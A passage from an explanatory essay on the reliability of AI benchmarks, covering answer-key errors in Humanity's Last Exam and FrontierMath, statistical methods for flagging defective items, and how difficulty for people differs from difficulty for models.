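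All seven models in the results table scored higher on the changed questions than on the corrected exam as a whole. Grok 4.1, for example, scored 43.1% on the changed questions and 29.0% overall. This would be expected if wrong answer keys had let fairly easy questions through the filter. But models also supplied evidence during the repairs, which may have shifted some keys toward the answers that models tend to give. The experts made the final decisions, and Qwen3-Max gained slightly less than the average model, so there is no sign that the repairs favored Alibaba's own system.

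The corrections also affect the finding that models are badly overconfident on the exam. The *Nature* paper reports calibration errors above 70% for most models, meaning their stated confidence was far from their accuracy. But a model that confidently gives the right answer will look overconfident if the answer key is wrong. After the corrections, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63% to 28% on the changed questions and from 45% to 36% on the full set. Some of the apparent overconfidence came from errors in the exam, but a good deal remains.

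Phan and colleagues have since launched HLE-Rolling, which they update with corrections and new questions. On the original exam, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led Scale AI's results for May 1, 2026 with 46.4%, followed by GPT-5.4 Pro with 44.3%. If all the disputed answers, 15.4% of the total, were wrong, a model that always answered correctly would score about 85%. At 46%, models still have many sound questions left to solve, but the defects will account for a growing share of their errors as they improve.

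### FrontierMath and other hard tests without a filter

A benchmark can have many errors even if its builders did not choose questions to defeat a model. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the original problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research organization Epoch AI. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), Epoch AI released a second version on June 12, 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

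The changelog lists 123 corrected and 5 removed problems in the first three tiers, and 12 corrected and 7 removed in Tier 4, the hardest. Including the removed problems, the first three tiers originally had 300 problems and Tier 4 had 50, so about 43% and 38% had known errors, respectively. The hardest problems were thus no more likely to have a known error than the rest. Errors in Tier 4 may be harder to find, though, and they were evidently harder to fix, since Epoch AI removed 7 of the 19 faulty problems there but only 5 of the 128 in the other tiers.

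Epoch AI had expected far fewer errors. Its earlier analysis, *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, reported known errors in 2% of the problems and, to be cautious, assumed that 10% had errors. It used this assumption to estimate that about 20% of the problems were probably beyond the models of the time. That estimate looks much too high if most of the errors later found were in problems that no model had solved.

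Checking a research-level problem can take nearly as long as solving it, and few people are qualified to do either. Many readers would notice a mistake in an ordinary exam question, but a research-level problem may have only its author and one or two reviewers to catch one. Difficulty can therefore lead to errors even without a filter, and when there is a filter, the two effects combine.

Benchmark builders can also introduce defects when they make existing items harder. *MMLU-Pro*, a more difficult successor to *MMLU*, includes extra options, written by a language model and intended to be wrong. *BenchMarker* found that these options lowered accuracy, as intended, but that some were implausible and others were correct, which left questions with more than one right answer. The toolkit's judgments are imperfect, since its best models agreed only moderately with people about writing flaws (0.50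 to 0.53 after correction for chance).

Correcting FrontierMath raised scores and left the rankings broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch AI's announcement. Corrections to *Humanity's Last Exam* also raised the scores of all seven models, by 7.8 to 11.5 points, and left their order unchanged except for separating two models that had been tied. Almost every model loses the point when the answer key is wrong, so these errors lower scores by similar amounts. They can still change the order of models whose scores are very close, as they did on *GSM8K*.

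### Finding the defective items

Experts can't recheck every item in a large benchmark, but they can use models' existing answers to choose which items to recheck. An item is worth rechecking if weak models tend to get it right and strong ones tend to get it wrong, a pattern that the one-parameter model can't capture.

Truong and colleagues use correlations to look for defective items. If a benchmark measures a single ability, a model that solves one item should be more likely to solve any other. They calculate how strongly success on each item correlates with success on the rest, and flag the items with the lowest correlations. Reviewers, most of them subject experts, then examined the 50 most suspicious items in each of nine benchmarks. In the benchmark where the method worked best, 84% of these items had real flaws.

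Some of the flaws were in the grading. One *GSM8K* question asks how much Peter paid for popsicles and ice cream, and the grading program accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", so models that wrote the amount in the question's own format lost the point. In AIR-Bench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests, one prompt uses slang to ask for a story about a scheming South Asian "bird", meaning a woman. Models that missed the slang and wrote about an actual bird got better safety scores.

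These correlations rest on the assumption that a benchmark measures a single ability. If it measures several, a sound item that tests an unusual one may look suspicious. Truong and colleagues also found that each of their statistics missed some bad items that others caught, and that the method worked better with more varied models. They recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organizations, which few new benchmarks can provide.

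Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use a model with four parameters per item to separate wrong keys from difficult questions. The probability that model $m$ matches the key on item $i$ is

$$P(y_{im} = 1) = c_i + (d_i - c_i)\,\frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_i(\theta_m - b_i)}}$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, $b_i$ is the item's difficulty and $a_i$ is how sharply the probability changes with ability. The floor $c_i$ is roughly the chance of matching the key by guessing, and the ceiling $d_i$ is the chance that an arbitrarily strong model matches it. On a difficult item with a correct key, the ceiling is near 1, and the chance of matching the key rises with ability, even if only the best models match it often. If the key is wrong, the ceiling can be near 0. On a four-option question, weak models that guess match the wrong key about 25% of the time,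 while strong models almost never do.

Land and Bikel fit each item twice, once with the ceiling fixed at 1 and once at 0, and compare how well the two versions explain the answers:

$$\Delta_i = L_i^{\text{zero}} - L_i^{\text{one}}$$

The two terms on the right are the average log-likelihoods per model with the ceiling at 0 and at 1. A positive value means that stronger models are less likely to match the key, so the item is flagged. They applied this to 114 models and about 19,000 items from seven benchmarks. Of the 874 flagged items, 81% had a wrong key or no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. Among the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had a wrong key. With more than 18,000 unflagged items, the 3% means that the method missed around 500 defective ones.

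These percentages are less reliable than they look, because GPT-5.4 labelled the keys as right or wrong after comparing the judgments of several strong models. If strong models make the same error on an item, the method will flag the item even if its key is correct, and GPT-5.4 may well confirm the mistake. A much simpler method, ranking items by how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the key, came close, with wrong keys in 91.5% of the top 200 items.

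Adversarial selection creates another problem for this method. If builders choose items that a strong model fails, weaker models may do better on them even when every answer key is correct, as BERT did on items written to fool RoBERTa. An audit of such a benchmark should exclude the target models and closely related models.

The method is also of little use when every model fails an item, because success then has no relationship with ability. Auditors can still check whether the models chose the same alternative answer. *From Small to Large* (2026) did this for medical exam questions it had given to 12 models. Claude Opus 5.5 judged 612 of the answer keys without seeing any model's answer. A second model-based reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, re-examined every objection.

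In this set, the hardest questions for models were often defective. The reviewer upheld the objection for at least 59 of the 107 questions that all 12 models had missed (55%), compared with 60 of the 445 on which the four leading models disagreed (13%) and at most 6 of 60 that all 12 had solved. For 94 of the 107, including the 59 with upheld objections, at least eight models had given the same answer, which differed from the key. Removing all 125 questions with upheld objections raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and changed the order only of two DeepSeek models that had been tied.

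When models agree on an answer that differs from the answer key, that is a reason to check the key, but it doesn't prove the key wrong. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) examined three models on MMStar, a test of questions about images. On 8.9% of the questions, all the usable answers agreed with each other but not with the key. But when two of the models were both marked wrong, they chose the same option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with the 26% to 27% expected if their errors were unrelated. Some of that overlap may come from wrong keys, and the rest from shared mistakes.

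Manual checks confirm that such signals are fallible. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) examined three suspicious GPQA Diamond questions and found independent support for a wrong answer key in only one. The second was ambiguous, and the third listed the same wrong option twice. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) compared its signals, based on the probabilities that models assign to each option, with expert verdicts on 373 *MMLU* questions. The verdicts came from *MMLU-Redux*, a set of rechecked questions introduced in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), and marked nine of the 373 as flawed. Each signal caught only two to four of those nine.

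Automatically deleting items where strong models' answers contradict the answer key would be another biased filter. It would remove sound questions that expose a mistake common to all the models, raising their scores even though the models had not improved. Someone who knows the subject needs to make the final decision and should be able to overrule both the models and the question's original writer.

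### Scoring against the spread of human answers

A question can also have a disputed answer because careful people read it differently. Some researchers argue that such items are informative if the score takes the disagreement into account. For the inference item in *Lost in Inference* that 69 of 100 people labelled contradiction and 31 neutral, builders could treat this split as the answer and measure how close a model comes to it. If $h_y$ is the share of people who choose label $y$ and $q_y$ is the model's probability for that label, a simple measure of distance is

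$$d = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_y |h_y - q_y|$$

A model that gives contradiction 95% and neutral 5% is off by 0.26, while one that gives them 65% and 35% is off by 0.04. With a single key, both would get full credit. A third model, at 45% and 55%, would get none, although it is off by 0.24, slightly less than the first. The item can therefore provide information that scoring with a single key loses.

This kind of scoring needs many more human labels. With five annotators, the standard error of a 69% share is about 21 percentage points, and with 100 it is still almost 5. Scoring this way also changes what the test measures, because predicting how people's answers will split is a different ability from working out what a sentence implies. A model might reason well and still misjudge how often people read carelessly. Builders should therefore report the result separately from ordinary accuracy.

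The approach makes little sense when the answer is a matter of fact. If many pharmacists had been misled by the same slides about ampules, scoring against their answers would reward the error. Disagreement about such a question is a reason to look up the standard and correct the answer key.

Phan and colleagues compare their 18% to the frequent disagreement among physicians on complex health topics. That comparison may fit some of the disputed questions, but the exam's rules required each question to have a single unambiguous answer that experts would accept. A question on which qualified experts reasonably differ therefore does not belong in the exam, even if nobody made a mistake. Land and Bikel similarly consider items without a clear best answer usable for training, where the noise averages out, but poor for ranking models against a single answer key.

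This distinction applies naturally to the 689 uncertain questions in *Humanity's Last Exam*. Zhai and colleagues recorded why each one was uncertain and what kind of specialist could resolve it. Specialists could correct the factual errors and collect a range of expert answers for any questions that are matters of judgment. Until they do, a score that leaves these questions out is easier to interpret than one that marks every answer that differs from the key as wrong.

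## Hard for people or hard for models?

An item with a correct answer key can still be hard for people and easy for models, or the reverse. Benchmark builders therefore have to decide whether to measure difficulty by models' failures, people's failures, or the gap between the two.

### Questions written to stump a quiz program

Quizbowl is an American quiz game for school and university teams. A moderator reads out a question that begins with obscure clues and ends with an easy one, and players can interrupt as soon as they know the answer. Writers order the clues by how hard they are for people, but this order doesn't always match how hard they are for computers. The word "martensite", for example, appears only in questions about steel, so a program that has learned this link can answer from that word alone.

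In *Trick Me If You Can*, Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018) gave quiz writers an interface that showed a program's top five guesses as they typed and highlighted the words that had influenced it most. One program searched for matching text and another was a small neural network. In their worked example, the answer is Johannes Brahms. The writer first mentions Karl Ferdinand Pohl, whose name appears in Brahms's Wikipedia article, and the program answers correctly. The writer then refers to Pohl only as the archivist of the Vienna Musikverein, and the program guesses Chopin. When it later recognizes "Variations on a Theme by Haydn", the writer gives the title in German instead.

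Both edits fool the program, but the first requires working out who the archivist was, while the second mainly requires some German.

In all, 115 writers produced 1,213 questions. A third program, which nobody had attacked, answered 32.4% of the first-round questions correctly, compared with 54.1% of ordinary questions. Wallace and colleagues then read 60 of the new questions and 60 from a high school championship to experienced players. The players answered 89.7% of the new questions and 84.2% of the championship questions correctly, a difference that could be due to chance. They also answered the new questions earlier, with 41.6% of the question still unread, compared with 28.3% for the championship questions.

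Few adversarial datasets come with such a check. For the 60 questions that players heard, it makes it unlikely that the programs failed because the wording was bad or the subject obscure. But it does not show that every question tests understanding. In a sample of 100 questions, 38% paraphrased familiar clues and 25% required several steps of reasoning, but 26% contained facts that were not in the programs' training data.

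The choice of questions could also decide who won a match. The best quiz program of the time had beaten a team of experts 475–200 on ordinary questions, but it lost 300–30 to a team of similar strength on 40 questions written to fool the search program. Questions that were hard for one model were also not always hard for another. Those written to fool the search program also fooled the neural networks, but those written to fool the neural network barely affected the search program.

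### AdvScore

Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, turned the comparison between people and models into a number, AdvScore. They fit a two-parameter item response model to the answers of both groups together. The probability that test-taker $i$, a person or a model, answers question $j$ correctly is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma_j(\beta_i - \theta_j)}}$$

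where $\beta_i$ is the test-taker's skill, $\theta_j$ is the question's difficulty and $\gamma_j$ is its discrimination, which determines how sharply success rises with skill. The one-parameter model gives every question the same discrimination.

The answer to "What is a capital of Georgia?" could be Atlanta or Tbilisi. If the answer key lists only one of them, skilled people may do no better than others, so the question's discrimination will be close to zero. "Who founded Tbilisi?" might have the same failure rate, but skilled people will get it right more often than others, so its discrimination will be high.

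AdvScore combines three quantities. The margin $\mu_j$ is the chance of success for a typical above-average person minus the chance for a typical above-average model. The ambiguity term $\delta_j$ measures how much the chances of success vary among the most skilled people. The third quantity, $\kappa_j$, rewards discrimination. Sung and colleagues calculate it from the area under a curve that describes how informative the question is at each level of skill. That area works out to be simply $\gamma_j$, so

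$$\text{AdvScore}_j = \frac{\mu_j}{1+\delta_j}\,(1+\kappa_j), \qquad \kappa_j = 1 - e^{-\gamma_j}$$

Suppose the typical skilled person has a skill of 1.5 and the typical skilled model 0.5, and a question has a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 2. The person's chance of answering correctly is 73% and the model's is 27%, which gives a margin of 0.46. Here $\kappa_j$ is 0.86, and if $\delta_j$ is 0.1, the question's AdvScore is 0.78. A dataset's AdvScore is the average over its questions.

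Sung and colleagues compared four datasets. TrickMe comes from *Trick Me If You Can*, FM2 contains statements to fact-check, and Bamboogle contains general knowledge questions that take two steps to answer. Sung's team built the fourth, AdvQA, with trivia experts who used a similar writing interface.

| Dataset | AdvScore | Margin | Ambiguity | Discrimination ($\kappa$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
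| TrickMe | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| FM2 | −0.07 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Bamboogle | −0.21 | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.93 |

The negative scores mean that models did better than people, but the result depends on which people took part. Bamboogle's human answers came from crowdworkers, one of whom answered "No idea" when asked who directed the highest-grossing film. AdvQA's came partly from eight teams of trivia experts, who would probably have known. AdvQA also leads partly because editors and players removed poor questions, leaving 182 of the original 399, and because the writers with the highest AdvScores won prizes.

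The scores also fell as models improved. TrickMe had the highest score with 2020 models but dropped sharply by 2024, while FM2 and Bamboogle have had negative scores since 2022. AdvQA declined least, but the strongest models in the comparison were from the GPT-4 and Llama 3 generation, so its score of 0.31 may not hold for current models.

A more basic problem is that people and models share a single skill scale. If discrimination is positive, as it should be for a sound question, the group with the higher typical skill is more likely to answer each question correctly. All the margins in a dataset then have the same sign, and the questions affect only their size. AdvScore therefore cannot identify the questions in Bamboogle on which people beat models, even if there are many. Sung and colleagues observe that every AdvQA question has a positive score, but the formula almost guarantees this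 when skilled people rank above skilled models overall.

The ambiguity term doesn't work as intended either. On the question about Georgia, discrimination is close to zero, so the fitted model gives every expert about the same 50% chance of success. With so little variation, the question gets almost no penalty. It still scores near zero because its margin is also near zero. The penalty is largest for questions that sharply separate the best people from the merely good, even though these questions may be clear.

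### More than one kind of skill

Gor, Daumé and colleagues (2024), in *Do great minds think alike?*, dropped the assumption of a single scale. They analyzed more than 300,000 answers to quiz questions from 155 people and about 70 AI systems, and gave each test-taker several skills. The chance of a correct answer depends on

$$\sum_k r_{jk}\,(s_{ik} - d_{jk})$$

where $s_{ik}$ is the test-taker's level on skill $k$, $d_{jk}$ is the question's difficulty on that skill and $r_{jk}$ is the skill's relevance to the question. The relevances for each question add up to 1.

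Suppose a person has a level of 2 on one skill and 0 on another, a model has the reverse, and a question has a difficulty of 1 on both. If the person's better skill has a relevance of 0.8 and the other 0.2, the sum is 0.6 for the person and −0.6 for the model, so their chances of answering correctly are 65% and 35%. If the two relevances are swapped, the chances swap too, so no single ranking of the two test-takers can produce both results.

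Five skills predicted the answers about as well as any larger number did. People did best on questions that hint at characters or events in fiction without naming anyone. Large language models did better on history questions with specific details, such as who died from a crossbow bolt while besieging a certain castle.

The names of the five skills are Gor and colleagues' interpretation. Most players had answered only a few dozen questions, so the researchers pooled many of them into groups, which hides differences between individuals. The questions had also been public since 2011, so models may have seen some in training. Still, the results are strong evidence that, at least in trivia, no single ranking of questions from easy to hard fits both people and models.

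### Questions that defeat people in a hurry

Some benchmark builders don't use models to select examples at all. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021), in *QuALITY*, built a reading comprehension test from stories and articles that average about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). They considered having writers look for questions that a model got wrong, but models were so bad at the task that the writers would have learned little from their failures. They also worried that this method would make the test less useful for comparing a full range of models. That is one of Bowman and Dahl's objections, and Bowman was also a co-author of *QuALITY*.

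Writers instead tried to write questions that people in a hurry would get wrong. Five people read each multiple-choice question, then had 40 seconds to search the text and another five seconds to answer. Three to five others read the whole text without a time limit, answered the question and judged whether it was clear. Pang and colleagues kept a question if a majority agreed on the answer and found the question clear. Questions that most of the hurried readers got wrong went into the hard subset, which contains 3,360 of the 6,737 questions.

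A hard question in *QuALITY* therefore comes with evidence that careful readers can answer it and that skimming usually fails. The evidence for any one question is thin because it rests on so few people. If each hurried reader has a 60% chance of getting a question right, there is a 32% chance that at least three of the five get it wrong. But new readers confirmed the overall quality of the answer keys, as their majority answer matched the key on 89.1% of a sample of hard questions and 97.0% of the others.

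Pang and colleagues wanted to test understanding of much of the text, but the procedure does not ensure that a question requires it. Readers judged that 26.1% of the hard questions and 21.7% of the easy ones needed at least a third of the text. They agreed poorly, so the real difference may be larger, but the time limit evidently also selects for other kinds of difficulty. *L-Eval* (2023), a benchmark that reuses 202 of the questions, found that extracted paragraphs were enough to answer most of them.

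Pang and colleagues found something similar when they used the right answer to select about 300 words of each text. Accuracy reached 78.3% with these excerpts, compared with 55.4% for the best model without excerpts chosen this way. They take the remaining gap between model and human accuracy as a sign that the questions require the full text. I think the result shows at least as clearly that a short excerpt is often enough, although text chosen for its similarity to the right answer also reveals that answer.

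The time limit also does not remove artifacts. A model that saw only the questions and options scored 43.3% overall and 38.2% on the hard subset, compared with 25% for guessing. The 45-second limit severely restricts a person, but a program can compare a question with every sentence in the text in that time.

### Questions that defeat skilled non-experts

GPQA gauges difficulty by testing people who lack expertise, rather than people who lack time as *QuALITY* does. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), GPQA's 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry come from experts in those fields. Skilled people outside the field got 34% right, even though they spent more than half an hour on average and could search the web. People who had or were working on a doctorate in the field got 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes identified in retrospect.

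The gap between expert and non-expert scores is useful evidence of validity. Experts should do better on a test of scientific expertise, and both groups should struggle with a question that is hard only because its wording is confusing. Each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond shows this gap, since both experts who checked it answered correctly and most of the non-experts did not.

This selection complicates comparisons with experts. Diamond includes only questions that the experts who checked them got right, so those experts' answers cannot be used to measure human performance on it. New experts would probably do worse, for the same reason that a model does better when retested on questions chosen because it got them wrong. The rule also drops questions that either expert missed, some of which may be sound and very difficult. Diamond should therefore be easier for experts than the rest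 of GPQA, even though it is hard for outsiders.

A model may not need the same expertise as a person to answer these questions. A non-expert with a search engine has to find the right sources and learn the background in half an hour, whereas a model has already trained on much of the scientific literature. The builders call the questions "Google-proof", which describes what people can do with a search engine. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* found a wrong answer key in Diamond, which suggests that two experts can also make the same mistake.

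No model took part in the selection described here, so neither design puts particular models at a disadvantage. But a test that is hard for people may not stay hard for models, and Diamond is now close to saturated.

### Easy for people, surprising when a model fails

*Humanity's Last Exam* collects questions that few experts can answer. For *Humanity's First Exam*, released in November 2026, Kelly and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead looked for tasks that people find easy and leading models sometimes fail. One task shows a neon sign and asks for the color of the third letter of each word.

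They defined categories of simple skills using examples that included new models' elementary mistakes, which people had shared widely on social media. They then wrote new prompts and gave each one four times to five models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. A prompt qualified if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. Reviewers also had to agree that the task was easy to explain, that ordinary people could solve it, and that a failure would look absurd given the model's other abilities, a criterion called "Shock Value". Each selected prompt became the seed of a family of four closely related prompts, which gave 544 prompts in 136 families.

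The failure requirement was lenient. If every model on the panel had a 97% chance of answering a prompt correctly, the panel would still have a 46% chance of making at least one error in 20 answers. The exam can therefore contain many prompts that good models nearly always get right, which fits the top five models' scores of 96% to 98% on single attempts.

Their average falls to 85.8% when a family counts only if the model gets all four prompts right consistently. Much of this drop follows from requiring several correct answers instead of one. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right 88.5% of the time and 16 in a row 61% of the time. Zhou and colleagues call this effect amalgamation.

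Whether that is a flaw depends on what the score is supposed to measure. Kelly and colleagues want to measure reliability, and 85.8% is informative for that purpose, since someone who automates a simple task needs it to work every time. It is not evidence that the models can't count mugs or recognize colors, because all five solved every family when given several chances. But across all 18 models tested, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than on text, so some of those errors probably reflect a real weakness.

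Because its prompts were selected for surprise, the exam is not a random sample of easy tasks. It leaves out seeds that the panel always got right, so it probably overstates how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Surprise also depends on what reviewers expect, so a well-known mistake may no longer shock them, however often models make it, while a rare and embarrassing one will. As expectations change, reviewers using the same criteria would choose different prompts. The exam is good evidence that absurd failures still happen, but as a measure of common sense or perception, it would need to be compared with equally simple tasks chosen without regard to models' mistakes.

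### Human ratings and model results on MATH-500

*MATH-500* is a set of 500 mathematics problems that people have rated for difficulty from 1 to 5. In *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) also used a two-parameter model, estimating the difficulty of the same problems from the answers of 140 language models.

Human difficulty levels and model-based estimates broadly agree. The median estimate generally rises from one human level to the next, but the estimates also spread out, so problems at the hardest human levels vary greatly in difficulty for models. Level 1 in geometry and level 3 in intermediate algebra are exceptions to the pattern. Qu and colleagues suggest that different things are difficult for people and models. But the set covers seven subjects, with only about 14 problems per level in each subject on average,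 so a few unusual problems could explain the exceptions.

Their measure of difficulty may also exaggerate the spread. They write a model's log-odds of success as $a_j\theta_i + b_j$, where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability and $a_j$ is the problem's discrimination, and use $-b_j$ as the difficulty. Suppose two problems, with discriminations of 0.5 and 2, both give a model of ability 1 an even chance of success. Their difficulties would nevertheless be 0.5 and 2. Dividing $-b_j$ by $a_j$ would remove this effect.

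In *RIDE*, too, human difficulty ratings of mathematics problems correlated only moderately with models' average accuracy (−0.52). These ratings are judgments and may not match how often people fail. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) therefore compares models with field tests on students, and looks for questions that are hard for students but trivial for models.

Models' failure rates can be a poor substitute for human ones, even when models rank items much as people do. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) describes a case in which difficulties estimated from models had a typical error of 1.90 on items that ranged only from −2 to 2. Assigning every item a difficulty of zero would almost certainly have been more accurate. Better models don't necessarily solve this, since smaller ones sometimes match people more closely. The mismatch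 may not matter for a benchmark that only compares models, but it matters a great deal for claims that a model performs at the level of a particular human group, such as good school students.

### Difficulty on a named ability

Zhou and colleagues do not have to choose between people and models, because their demand ratings do not depend on who fails an item. Eleven of the 18 scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The remaining two, volume and atypicality, cover features that make an item harder without requiring more ability or knowledge. An item is atypical if it is unlike the material models have probably seen in training. A separate rating, from 0 to 100, describes how hard the answer is to guess, which depends mainly on the item's format.

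Builders can use the ratings to check a benchmark before any model takes it. Zhou and colleagues check whether its items cover a range of levels of the ability it claims to measure (sensitivity) and require no other abilities (specificity). Many of the benchmarks they examined fail at least one of these tests. Full specificity is probably too strict, since a mathematical word problem always requires some reading. But a builder can keep the reading demand low, or at least equal across easy and hard problems, so that it doesn't determine which ones are hard.

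This ties difficulty to the intended ability much more directly than a failure rate does. In the Brahms question, replacing Pohl's name with a description should raise the demand for reasoning or knowledge of music, while translating the title should mostly raise the demand for language. A failure rate would show only that both edits made the question harder.

The connection between an item's rubric ratings and its difficulty for models still needs testing, because a model may reach the answer without the abilities the item is meant to require. For example, an item rated high for logical reasoning may have wording that gives the answer away. One check is whether models' accuracy falls as one rated demand rises and the others stay the same. If it doesn't, either the ratings are wrong or the models are solving the items in some other way.

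Zhou and colleagues report that their ratings predict success on individual items, including items from new benchmarks, better than methods based on text embeddings or a fine-tuned model. This shows that the ratings track difficulty. It is weaker evidence that the difficulty comes from the intended abilities, because Zhou and colleagues expect volume, atypicality and guessability to account for an important part of the predictions. A benchmark builder would want to know how well the ratings for the intended ability predict success among items alike in those three respects.
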